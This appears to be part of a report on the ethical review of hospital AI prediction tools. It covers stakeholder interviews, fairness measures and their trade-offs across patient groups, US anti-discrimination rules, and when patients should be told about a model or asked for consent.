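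1. **Intake interview.** The assessors ask the proposer team how the tool works and where it will fit into care, and start a list of possible ethical issues. They also consult the hospital's data scientists and quality leaders.
2. **Individual interviews.** They speak with eight to ten people in all, from three groups: proposers, clinicians who will use the tool, and patients. If a pilot is under way, they can interview clinicians who already use it. The interviews are semi-structured, which means that the assessors prepare topics but can follow up on unexpected answers. The topics include benefits, burdens, privacy, consent, cost and bias.
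3. **Patient focus group.** Four members of a standing patient panel discuss the tool with a moderator over video.
4. **Thematic analysis.** The assessors read the transcripts, label each passage by its subject, and compare what different people said about the same subject.
5. **Checks on the draft.** The patient panel and a group of AI ethics experts review the draft report. The experts look for missing issues and weak recommendations.
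6. **Report.** The proposer team and the health system receive the findings, along with recommendations for the workflow and for monitoring. A committee of the health system then decides whether to go ahead.

The assessors also coach the proposers on how to improve their plan. This makes the proposers more likely to cooperate, but an assessor who has helped improve a plan may find it harder to recommend rejecting it. HEAL-AI reports that it does sometimes help the organization turn a plan down.

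The panel began in fall 2024 with ten volunteers HEAL-AI had recruited from an existing group of patient and family advisers. It had 14 members by 2026. According to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, members receive in-person training in the basics of AI, can attend further events, and are paid for their time. Before each focus group, the assessors send a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, why its proposers want it, how well it performs and how it might affect patients and staff.

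The assessors ask patients directly about matters that professionals might otherwise decide for them, such as how to balance false positives against missed cases, the value judgment behind every threshold. In an editorial summarized in Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*, Mello writes that people with long experience of care at the hospital can also point out faults in the workflows that a tool will become part of. After a year, she and her co-authors judged the patients' advice valuable and found that it did not delay assessments. These findings are encouraging, but they come from the program itself, since Mello and Char run the panel and the other two authors belong to it.

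### Finding value collisions

The assessors compare the groups to find value collisions, which are points where groups affected by a model want different things from its design or use. Char reasons that building and deploying a model involves a series of decisions, and that people's preferences about each one reflect their values. Ethical problems are most likely to emerge where groups disagree about a decision.

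A reviewer can apply this by listing the decisions and writing down each group's answer. For the artery model, the invented results might look like this:

| Decision | Doctors proposing the model | Nurses who phone patients | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set the threshold | Low, to find more of the 600 | High enough to finish each day's calls | Divided between fear of a missed disease and fear of needless tests |
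| How many times to call | Once, then send a letter | Once | Until someone reaches them |
| Who follows up if a patient misses the test | The patient's regular doctor | The proposing doctors | Anyone, provided somebody does |

In the last row, the proposers and the nurses each expect someone else to do the work, so a patient who misses the test could be forgotten. Reviewers can see this only by comparing the answers, because each one sounds sensible by itself.

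Cagliero, Deuitch and colleagues (2023) tested the approach in *A framework to identify ethical concerns with ML-guided care workflows*. They studied a Stanford model that estimates hospital patients' risk of dying, so that staff can offer advance care planning to those at high risk. In advance care planning, patients discuss what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The researchers interviewed 17 people: designers of the model, clinicians, administrators and patients. They drew their categories from the transcripts and did not start from a fixed list of principles. They found five value collisions:

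1. how end-of-life conversations should fit into care, and how staff should introduce the model's output
2. who should receive the predictions
3. how to weigh the benefits against the harms
4. whether the designers owe patients and clinicians a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put those people's interests first
5. whether and how to protect early research from outside pressure, such as news coverage, before it is complete.

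One interview shows why a narrow statement of intended use matters. Char quotes an interviewee whose colleagues had asked whether the model could identify patients with less than 24 hours to live. The hospital could then place them under observation without formally admitting them, and "if they die in Obs, they don't count as a death". The interviewee was horrified. Technical validation would not have uncovered the request, because the model might have predicted these deaths accurately.

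Char also describes a disagreement between patients and designers over what to do when the prediction is right but the conversation is inappropriate. A patient may well be dying and still not want to discuss it that week. The designers saw a correct flag as a success, so they had less reason to plan for such cases.

The design team responded by looking for other ways to fit the model into care. It made clear that it had evaluated the predictions only for identifying a need for advance care planning, not for other uses related to death. It also decided to shield the research from outside scrutiny until it had completed studies with defined endpoints.

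The first two changes follow from what people said in the interviews, and the second addresses the request about observation beds. The third is more questionable. Premature publicity can distort a study, but patients whose doctors already see the predictions may have a strong interest in outside scrutiny, and the designers benefit from avoiding it. A reviewer should not let the designers settle this conflict, because their own interests are at stake.

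The method can also miss unfairness, because the groups interviewed may agree on something that is unfair to others. Everyone interviewed about the artery model might welcome faster vascular appointments for flagged patients, but the people who would then wait longer, perhaps referred from another clinic, would not have been interviewed. Reviewers therefore need to ask who else uses the same staff, beds and appointments, and include at least one of those people.

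### Applying the method to language models

Hospitals are also adopting large language models, which produce text instead of a risk score. Char and colleagues (2026) describe the same process applied to two of these tools, one that drafts nurses' end-of-shift notes and another that writes clinical notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. The interviews revealed ethical issues with both, which the health system could address before deployment or monitor afterwards.

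The interview approach transfers fairly easily to software that drafts notes, because the questions about people, work and decisions don't depend on the kind of output. The factual groundwork has to change because a drafted note has no threshold or false positive rate. Reviewers need to know how often the draft leaves out something important or includes something that never happened, and whether the nurse who signs it has time to notice.

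Some tools need both sets of facts. One of the sample assessments in HEAL-AI's *Resources* covers a language-model tool that estimates the chance of overturning an insurer's refusal to pay and then drafts the appeal. Reviewers would have to examine the letter as a piece of writing and the estimate as a prediction, since a low score could mean that nobody appeals on a patient's behalf.

### How far to trust the findings

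Eight to ten interviews are few, especially across three groups. Suppose the assessors interview three patients and hear four more in the focus group. If a share *p* of all patients have a certain concern and would mention it, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen patients raises it is:

chance of hearing the concern = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With seven patients, the chance of finding a concern is 99% if half of all patients share it, 52% if a tenth do, and 13% if a fiftieth do. Having all 14 panel members read the draft raises the total to 17 patients, and the chance of finding a concern shared by a tenth of patients to 83%. A few interviews will therefore probably find common concerns but may well miss those of small groups. They cannot measure how common any view is. If three of four patients in a focus group prefer a low threshold, the reviewer has learned that some patients have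 this preference and why, but not that most do.

Reviewers can partly compensate by choosing interviewees deliberately. For the artery model, they might look for a patient who needs an interpreter, one who often misses appointments and one who has had a false alarm. They should also check a complaint even if only one person raises it. If one nurse predicts that the calls will take twenty minutes each, someone can time a few.

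The calculation assumes random selection, but the panel's members are volunteers. They already advised the hospital, they have time for meetings, and some had long careers in computer science. HEAL-AI sought variety in health conditions, disability, ethnicity, age and profession, but people who distrust the hospital or rarely get care there are unlikely to join its advisory program. Training members to understand false positives can make their advice more useful, but it also makes them less like the patients who will answer the phone. A hospital could use the individual interviews to hear from people outside the panel, recruiting some of them from waiting rooms or community clinics.

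Most interviewees also have to judge a tool they have never used. The Michigan label study had the same weakness, because its hepatitis C model was hypothetical. People often predict their own reactions badly, and a doctor who expects to question every flag may stop doing so after a month. The explanation patients receive also depends on what the proposers told the assessors, so an optimistic proposer can influence the answers. A concrete scenario, such as "A nurse you don't know phones on Tuesday and says you may have a disease in your arteries", will get a more realistic response than a question about attitudes to AI. If the hospital runs a pilot, the assessors should go back to the same people afterwards and ask which of their predictions were wrong.

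How much staff time and money the process takes is harder to judge. Nine interviews and a focus group, each about an hour long, produce about ten hours of recordings. Staff must arrange the sessions, then transcribe, analyze and write up the recordings. The panel holds monthly focus groups, so if each one covers a single tool, it can consider about a dozen tools a year. Stanford has also had research grants to support the work. Char says more study is needed on whether the process suits hospitals with different resources, whether proposers act on the recommendations, and whether the recommendations help patients.

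A smaller hospital could start with HEAL-AI's free sample reports and templates and hold four or five interviews of its own. It should interview few of the proposers, who have already made their case in writing, and more of the staff who will act on the score and the patients those staff will call.

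## Checking fairness across patient groups

Interviews seldom reveal that a model works less well for some patients than for others. Patients the model misses don't get a phone call, so they have no obvious reason to complain, and staff see only the patients it flags. Reviewers therefore have to use data to look for differences in performance between patient groups. They should start with what the model predicts, because a model that accurately predicts the wrong outcome can pass every later check.

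### Whether the predicted outcome stands in for need

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for one of these programs at a large academic hospital. The algorithm automatically put forward everyone with a score in the top 3%. The study compared patients' scores with the illnesses in their records, for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients.

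At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap arose because the developer had trained it to predict what a patient's care would cost over the next year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores.

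The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. To test their explanation, they trained new models on the same data and changed only the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The developer then found the same problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a score combining predictions of cost and health, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

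Checking calibration by race would not have caught the problem, because predicted costs matched actual costs about equally well in both groups. Reviewers therefore need to ask which entry in the record the developer used as the outcome, and which patients might need care without having that entry.

If the artery model's developer used recorded diagnoses, a test against the same records would not reveal the cases that doctors missed. Suppose 10% of one group and 5% of everyone else have the disease, but doctors have diagnosed only half of the cases in the first group. Both recorded rates are then 5%, so the model will treat the two groups as equally at risk and the test will seem to confirm this. The clinic can discover the error only by examining some patients whose records show no diagnosis.

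### Who is missing from the data

A model designed to predict the right outcome can still be inaccurate for some patients because its training data included few people like them. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh et al., 2025) gives several examples from heart disease and diabetes. A diabetes score from the Framingham study, whose participants were disproportionately White, overestimated risk for White Americans and underestimated it for Black Americans. SCORE2, a European model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, performs worse in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and those of non-Dutch origin.

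Some people who build these tools doubt that this can happen in their own field. Aquino, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, interviewed 72 people who develop, regulate or use medical AI or represent patients. Most thought bias was a problem, but a small group did not, and one clinician argued that "a rib fracture is a rib fracture" whatever the patient's race. That may be true of rib fractures, but the article also cites a skin cancer model, trained mainly on images of light skin, that was about half as accurate for African American patients.

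The interviewees also disagreed about who should fix the problem. Some developers thought obtaining representative data was a job for people outside science and technology. A vendor may tell a reviewer something similar. The hospital can't rebuild the training data itself, but it can limit the model's use to patients the data represent, or make the purchase conditional on a local test.

The simplest check is to compare the makeup of the training data with that of the hospital's own patients. Comparing those patients with the people who live nearby can also show who never becomes a patient, and a model that screens records cannot flag these people because they have no record. In *Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, Kim and Sendak include census figures among the sources for the equity framework they helped develop at the Health AI Partnership.

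The information about patients who are in the data can also be poor. A widely used score for Crohn's disease in children depends partly on the symptoms that families report. Chakradeo and colleagues warn that families with low health literacy may report fewer symptoms, which lowers the child's score and may delay treatment. Adding more of these families to the training data would not by itself supply the missing symptoms. Reviewers should ask which inputs depend on whether a patient has seen a doctor, spoken the doctor's language or filled in a form.

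### Accuracy and calibration in each group

Suppose the artery clinic's 10,000 patients fall into two groups, A and B. The last column of the table shows what happens if the clinic lowers the threshold for group B only.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Have the disease | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Have it and flagged | 340 | 120 | 170 |
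| Have it and missed | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| False alarms | 760 | 90 | 270 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Positive predictive value | 30.9% | 57.1% | 38.6% |

At the original threshold, group B has a fifth of the patients, a third of the illness and 80 of the 140 missed cases. The overall sensitivity of 76.7% hides this because two-thirds of the ill patients are in group A. A reviewer who looked only at positive predictive value would conclude that the model worked better for group B, where 57.1% of flags are right, than for group A, where 30.9% are. Both measures are correct, but positive predictive value covers only the patients who get a call, and sensitivity also accounts for the ill patients who needed one and didn't get it.

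Sensitivity by group is harder to measure than the table suggests, because someone has to find out which unflagged patients are ill. A group that gets fewer tests will have more undiscovered cases. If only 40 of group B's 80 missed cases were ever diagnosed, the clinic would calculate a sensitivity of 120 in 160, or 75%, and the gap between the groups would look much smaller than it is. During the silent trial, the clinic could invite a random sample of unflagged patients from each group for a test. The sample would need to be fairly large, since only about 4% of unflagged patients in group B and fewer than 1% in group A have the disease.

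Reviewers should also check calibration separately in each group, especially near the threshold, where a small error can change whether a patient gets a call. Lowering group B's threshold flags 230 more patients, of whom 50 (about 22%) have the disease. If the model estimated these patients' risk at around 10%, it understated that risk by about half.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Most of the proposed measures for comparing groups use the figures in the table. Chakradeo and colleagues define several of them. "Equality of opportunity" means equal sensitivity across groups, and "equalized odds" means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. "Predictive rate parity" means that flags are correct equally often in each group, and so are decisions not to flag. "Equal calibration" means that the model is well calibrated in every group.

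A model usually cannot satisfy every definition of fairness that sounds reasonable. Suppose a clinic lowers the threshold for group B so that sensitivity is 85% in both groups. The false positive rate stays at 10% in group A but rises from 5% to 15% in group B. Healthy patients in group B were half as likely as those in group A to get a false alarm, and they are now one and a half times as likely.

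The conflict would remain if the clinic had a better model. Suppose it found one with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. In group B it would flag 170 patients correctly and 180 wrongly, so a flag would be right 48.6% of the time, against 30.9% in group A. The reason is that group B has twice the rate of disease. Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend:

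false positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value]

The middle term is 0.053 for group A and 0.111 for group B. If the groups have the same sensitivity and the same positive predictive value, group B's false positive rate must be about 2.1 times group A's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for calibration. A score that is calibrated in each group cannot also give both groups the same average score among ill patients and the same average score among healthy patients, unless the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the score predicts perfectly. Neither exception is common in medicine.

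Vendors who want to show that a model is fair, and critics who want to show that it is unfair, can therefore nearly always find a measure that supports them. Reviewers should choose their measure before they see the results and explain their choice, or they will be tempted to pick one that supports the decision they already favor.

### Equal error rates or one threshold

People who want to equalize error rates point out that someone in group B who has the disease has a 60% chance of a call, while someone equally ill in group A has an 85% chance. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who proposed the equal-sensitivity standard in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that it creates an incentive to improve the model. If a model predicts poorly for one group, the standard shifts the burden of the poor predictions from that group to the institution, which can improve them. The artery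 clinic would have to make 230 more calls until it found better information about group B.

However, 180 of those 230 calls go to healthy people in group B, who then face the worry and the tests. The clinic could also satisfy equalized odds without helping anyone, by flagging another 380 healthy patients in group A at random, which would make both false positive rates 15%.

Those who favor one calibrated threshold, such as Corbett-Davies and Goel in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), think patients with the same risk should get the same offer. If the clinic set its threshold at 25% for group A and lower for group B, a patient in group B with a risk of 18% could get a call while a patient in group A with a risk of 24% would not. Corbett-Davies and Goel also point out that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so unequal rates do not by themselves prove that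 anyone has treated the groups differently.

Calibration is a weak protection against unfairness. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 patients in group B have the disease. A model that gave every patient in the group a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but with a threshold of 25% it would flag none of the 200.

Checking calibration near the threshold resolves some apparent conflicts between the two camps. About 22% of the 230 extra patients in group B are ill. If the clinic's threshold is a predicted risk of 15%, these patients all scored below that, so the model understates their risk. Correcting the scores would bring many of them above the threshold, and both camps should support the correction. If the threshold is 25%, the scores may be accurate, and including these patients would mean making an exception for group B.

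Age limits for breast screening use age as a crude risk score, but the same age may not mean the same risk in every patient group. Chakradeo and colleagues cite US research suggesting that screening would have to begin ten years earlier for Black women than for White women to achieve similar detection rates.

Where the disagreement is real, the choice should depend on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a cheap, safe test and the clinic has room for more patients, there is a good argument for lowering group B's threshold, because a missed illness harms the patient far more than an unnecessary test. The argument is weaker if appointments are scarce, because each extra call to someone in group B would displace a call to someone in group A at higher risk, and the clinic would find fewer ill patients overall. In either case, reviewers would do well to ask first why the model misses so many people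 in group B. The cause may be a missing test result or an untranslated questionnaire, and correcting it could help find more of the ill patients without adding false alarms.

### Race as an input

The experts whom Aquino and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about whether developers should include race and ethnicity in their models. The strongest case against including them is a calculator, introduced in 2007, that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean. It gave African American and Hispanic women a lower chance than other women with the same medical history. Chakradeo and colleagues describe how clinicians who relied on it disproportionately steered non-White women toward another cesarean, which carries greater surgical risk and a slower recovery. The lower success rates in the data probably reflected income, education and insurance rather than anything about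 the women's bodies. The developers removed race from the calculator in 2021.

But leaving race out can also harm the group it is meant to protect. Suppose that among patients with otherwise identical records, 10% in group A and 20% in group B have artery disease, and that group A is four times as large. A model that doesn't include group will give all of them a risk of 12%. With a threshold of 15%, it will flag nobody, even though the risk in group B is 20%. The diabetes score that underestimated risk for Black Americans would have misled doctors in the same direction.

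Whether a model should use race depends partly on what the score is for and what race stands for in the data. In the childbirth calculator, a pessimistic estimate took an option away from women, whereas in a screening model a higher estimate gives patients more access to a test. If race stands for poverty or poor access to care, the developer should try to measure those directly, which would also help poor patients of other races. Race is also a broad category that a clerk may have recorded wrongly, so if it has a large effect in a model, that effect deserves an explanation.

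A model can still reflect race when race is not an input, because a patient's address, insurance and past spending all carry information about it, as the cost algorithm showed. A hospital that leaves race out of a model therefore still needs to record it for testing.

### Groups too small to test

Suppose 120 of the clinic's patients need an interpreter, 12 of them have the disease, and the model finds 8 of those 12. The sensitivity is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval, a standard range for the uncertainty due to chance, runs from about 39% to 86%. The model may work as well for these patients as it does for group A, or much worse than it does for group B, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be true but nearly worthless. Groups shrink quickly when reviewers combine characteristics, for example to check results for older women in group B.

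When a patient group is too small to check reliably, the best solution is more data, where it is available. The vendor or other hospitals using the same model may be able to pool their results, and the clinic can extend the silent trial. Merging small groups into one called "other" gives a larger sample but may average together people for whom the model performs very differently.

If the numbers remain too small, reviewers can examine individual cases. Reading the records of the four patients the model missed might show that all four had their earlier tests at a hospital abroad, which would be more informative than the percentage. The clinic then has to decide whether to use the model for this group. Excluding these patients protects them from an untested tool but also denies them any benefit it brings. For the artery model, where a flag only adds an offer of a test, it seems better to include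 them, keep the ordinary routes to diagnosis open, and set a date for checking the accumulated results. A model used to decide who loses a service should need better evidence.

### Who receives the resulting care

Patients in two groups can receive unequal care even when a model is equally accurate for both. Suppose the clinic lowers group B's threshold so that the model finds 85% of the ill patients in each group. Nurses then phone the flagged patients during working hours. Of those correctly flagged, 80% in group A come in for a test but only 50% in group B, who more often have jobs they cannot leave. The clinic therefore tests 68% of the ill patients in group A (272 of 400) and 42.5% of those in group B (85 of 200). Evening appointments might narrow this gap more than any change to the model. Kim and Sendak warn that algorithmic fairness and health equity may not align, so their framework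 covers both the model and the setting in which staff will use it.

Sometimes the action planned in response to a prediction is unfair. An informatics leader interviewed for *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) described a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, so that a clinic can book a second patient into the same slot. The patients it flags include people who use wheelchairs or have no transportation. If they do come, they find the clinic overbooked. Better predictions would not remove this unfairness, but the clinic could use the same score to offer these patients a ride.

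Few hospitals seem to have been asking whether their models are fair across patient groups. In one study, researchers interviewed 17 people responsible for data or informatics at 13 US academic medical centers between October 2022 and January 2023. They left questions about inequity until the end to see whether the subject would come up without prompting. People at nine centers mentioned concerns about equity or bias, but only four centers made it a priority in governing their models. Even at those four, this generally depended on one person's interest.

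Most of those who discussed equity treated it as a property of the model, to be judged from the training data, the inputs and the accuracy in each group. Fewer asked what would happen to the patients afterwards. At one center that combined the two approaches, data scientists checked whether inputs such as ZIP codes stood in for race, and asked whether a difference in performance reflected a real difference in health or a difference in the care patients had received.

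The sample is small, and practice may have improved since the interviews, which predate the current federal rule on discriminatory tools. But the researchers added centers that experts knew for their advanced informatics, and academic centers have more data staff than most hospitals. Even so, one interviewee's center had about half of a statistician's time for this work. Several interviewees worried that smaller hospitals run vendors' models as delivered.

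Thorough equity reviews also take a lot of work. The framework that Kim and Sendak present has 37 procedures for an existing AI product and 34 for a new one, and they say it takes significant expertise and staff effort. They also report a concern that hospitals could use it as a "rubber stamp" to display a commitment to equity while changing little. A small hospital could reasonably complete the four counts for its two or three largest groups and then ask how many patients in each group will actually get the test.

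### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 regulation applies this to tools that support clinical decisions. Its current text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), covers automated and non-automated tools alike, and Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists formulas, calculators and flowcharts among them. The regulation has three parts:

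- A hospital must not discriminate on any of these grounds through its use of such a tool.
- It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties took effect on 1 May 2025. They cover only models that use a listed characteristic as an input. Most clinical prediction models use age or sex, so both duties apply to them. However, a hospital could overlook a model that uses none of the listed characteristics but harms one group through a stand-in such as cost. The general prohibition applies whatever the inputs are.

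The regulation is still in force, but its reach is less certain since a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity in October 2025. The official notice of that ruling in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision support tools. The federal health department, HHS, said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability, as well as the sex discrimination protections that the ruling left intact.

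In July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability, which covers neutral practices that harm one group more than others, even unintentionally, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI covers race, color and national origin. The department will now look for intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge (2026), an association of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its grounds and enforcement methods from Title VI and three other laws, so it is unclear how far a hospital is still liable under it for an unintended racial disparity. Disability claims rest on a different law. In one such claim, *CVS v. Doe*, people with HIV argued that a requirement to use mail-order pharmacies had a discriminatory effect on them (CHLPI, 2025).

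The July change also affects what a hospital may do about a gap it finds. According to LeadingAge, HHS removed a provision that allowed organizations to give special consideration to race, color or national origin to reach groups they were serving inadequately. If groups A and B are racial groups, a lower threshold for B could now expose the clinic to a claim of intentional discrimination, so it should get legal advice before setting one. Language groups may raise the same issue, because the Section 1557 regulation counts the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group as part of national origin. The clinic would take less legal risk by correcting a faulty input, lowering the threshold for everyone or offering evening appointments to all flagged patients, and each of these steps could help it find or treat some of the group B patients it now misses.

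## Deciding what patients should be told or asked

After a clinic decides whom its model will flag, it has to decide what to tell those patients and whether they may refuse. Different consent rules apply to using patients' records to build a model, using the model in their care, and enrolling them in a study of it.

### Three questions about consent

Developers need the records of past patients, and US hospitals usually supply them without asking those patients. Under HIPAA, a hospital may use identifiable records for treatment, payment and its own operations, including quality improvement, without the patients' permission. Research on identifiable records normally requires each patient's written authorization, unless a review board waives it because the privacy risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. HIPAA does not cover properly de-identified records.

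When a doctor uses the finished model in a patient's care, the ordinary rules of informed consent require the doctor to explain the risks, benefits and alternatives of a proposed treatment. It is less clear whether the doctor must also mention the prediction that led to the proposal. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some US jurisdictions require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would disclose, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Courts have decided few cases about AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. In the artery clinic, doctors would need a patient's agreement to the test but probably not to the score.

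Studying the model is research, so patients would normally have to consent. If the clinic called a random half of the flagged patients and compared the two halves, it would be running an experiment on all of them. A review board could waive consent only under certain conditions, including that the risk is minimal and that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver. Withholding some patients' scores to collect data for retraining also raises the question of consent.

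Permission to use a patient's records, to include her in a study, or to use the model in her care does not extend to the other two. For example, a patient who signed a form allowing research on her records has not agreed to be phoned about the condition of her arteries. A privacy office usually handles the records and a review board handles the study, so ethical reviewers mostly have to deal with the use of the model in care.

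### What patients say they want

Most Americans want to know when their doctors use AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). More thought they should be told if AI helps make a diagnosis (81%) than if it schedules an appointment (56%). Only 16% believed their own providers had used AI, and 46% were not sure.

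An earlier survey had a similar result. In 2023, Platt, Nong and colleagues asked 2,021 US adults how true it was that notification of AI use in health care was important to them (*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2024). About 63% chose "very true" and 5% chose "not at all true".

Fewer people want to be asked for permission than want to be told. In a November 2025 survey, described in the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, 54% of US adults wanted to give permission each time AI was used for clinical purposes such as diagnosis. Another 32% wanted only a notice, and 14% wanted neither. The survey had 3,000 participants, but each answered one of three sets of questions, so these figures probably come from about 1,000 people. In the same survey, 45% wanted to give permission even for AI in billing or scheduling. Some of these answers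 may reflect a general wariness of AI more than a considered view of each use.

Patients' views vary more in the smaller studies. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils in one hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. On a five-point scale, the members agreed that all patients should be informed (4.48) but were close to neutral on whether patients should be able to opt out (3.33). All but one were White, and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants thought it important to be told about every use of AI in their care. But a patient quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of his doctor, "It's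 his tool, he doesn't need to tell me."

The large surveys are good evidence that hospitals should not keep their models secret. They are weaker evidence about how to tell patients, because they asked about AI in general and not about a score that runs in the background on everyone's records. Survey respondents could also ask for notices without having to read any, whereas a hospital patient might have to read a dozen.

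White respondents wanted to be notified more than Black respondents did in both the Pew survey and the 2023 survey. Platt and colleagues suggest that notification may be necessary but not sufficient, so a hospital should not expect a leaflet to gain the trust of patients who already distrust it. The hospital can also ask its own patients about notification, as HEAL-AI does with its panel.

### Asking, telling or doing neither

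Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, start from the legal idea that patients should receive material information, meaning information that would matter to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. They cite surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. Many patients might therefore see their care differently if they knew about a model. But doctors rarely mention automatic electrocardiogram readers or simple risk scores, which also affect treatment.

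Drawing on interviews with patients and others, they give hospitals a choice between asking permission, telling patients, and doing neither. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* describes the two factors that decide between them:

- the risk of physical harm from the tool
- how far patients can exercise agency in response to a disclosure, for example by declining a test.

The framework is for tools that a human oversees, because autonomous AI was rare in health care, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025).

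On this reasoning, the case for asking patients is strongest when a tool could injure them and they have a real alternative. Reviewers have the most reason to skip both telling and asking when the risk is low and patients could do nothing with the information. If a tool is dangerous and patients cannot avoid it, reviewers should first insist on better evidence or a safer workflow, because telling patients about the tool does not make it safer.

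The table applies the two factors to three models. The judgments in it are illustrations and do not come from Mello, Char and Xu.

| Model | Physical harm if it goes wrong | What a patient could do if told | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for patients deteriorating on a ward | Possibly serious, if staff relax when no alert sounds | Very little | Neither at the bedside, but describe it publicly |
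| Artery screening model | Usually limited: an unnecessary test or a missed chance of diagnosis | Decline the test or opt out of screening | Tell patients during the call, and ask before the test |
| Mortality score that prompts a talk about end-of-life care | Small from the talk, serious if staff use the score to limit treatment | Refuse or postpone the talk, or decline to hear the estimate | Ask before the talk |

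The deterioration alert checks every patient on the ward and calls a nurse when a patient's score crosses the threshold. The hospital need not tell each patient about the alert, because a feverish patient at night can't do much with the information, and a patient who opted out would be watched less closely than the others. If a patient asks why the nurse has come, the hospital should still answer honestly. The model could still harm patients, and they have no useful choice about its use, so the hospital has a greater duty to test it thoroughly.

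With the artery model, the patient has a choice to make, and the nurse can explain the model in two sentences: "A computer program that checks our patients' records suggests you may have a disease in your arteries. About one in three of the people it picks out have it." The second sentence matters more, because a patient who hears only the first may assume that the disease is nearly certain. The clinic also needs to disclose the model to the 8,690 patients who never get a call. Its public notice should say that not getting a call doesn't rule out the disease, since 140 of these patients have it.

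Asking a patient's permission to calculate the mortality score can itself upset her. If a doctor asks, "May we calculate your chance of dying this year?", the patient learns what the doctor is worried about before agreeing to discuss it. It is kinder to describe the program in general terms in the hospital's public information, and then ask the patient whether she would like to talk about what care she would want if she became sicker. Whether she wants to hear the estimate is a separate question. If she asks why the doctor has raised the subject now, the doctor should mention the score.

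A patient who agrees to talk has not agreed to other uses of the score. Stein and colleagues write that a prediction of death within three months may pose little risk in itself, but they warn that staff in an acute care setting could treat it as a sign that treatment is futile and withhold care that would help. The hospital needs rules to prevent this, because patients cannot guard against a use they don't know about.

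Patients should be told more during a pilot than in later use. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* notes that experimental or transitional use may require more detailed disclosure. The artery clinic's nurses could add that the program is new and that the clinic is still finding out whether it helps.

Mello, Char and Xu want health care organizations to be open about their use of AI and to involve patients in governing it, even where patients do not need individual notice. A hospital could disclose its use of AI on a web page that lists each model, what it predicts, who acts on the result and whom to contact with an objection.

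Stein and colleagues propose a different scale, on which every patient gets at least a general disclosure. They add a middle level called assent, in which a patient agrees after a brief explanation, as people do before a nurse inserts an intravenous line. They reserve full informed consent, with a discussion of risks and alternatives, for high-risk systems and for intermediate-risk ones where refusing would increase the patient's risk.

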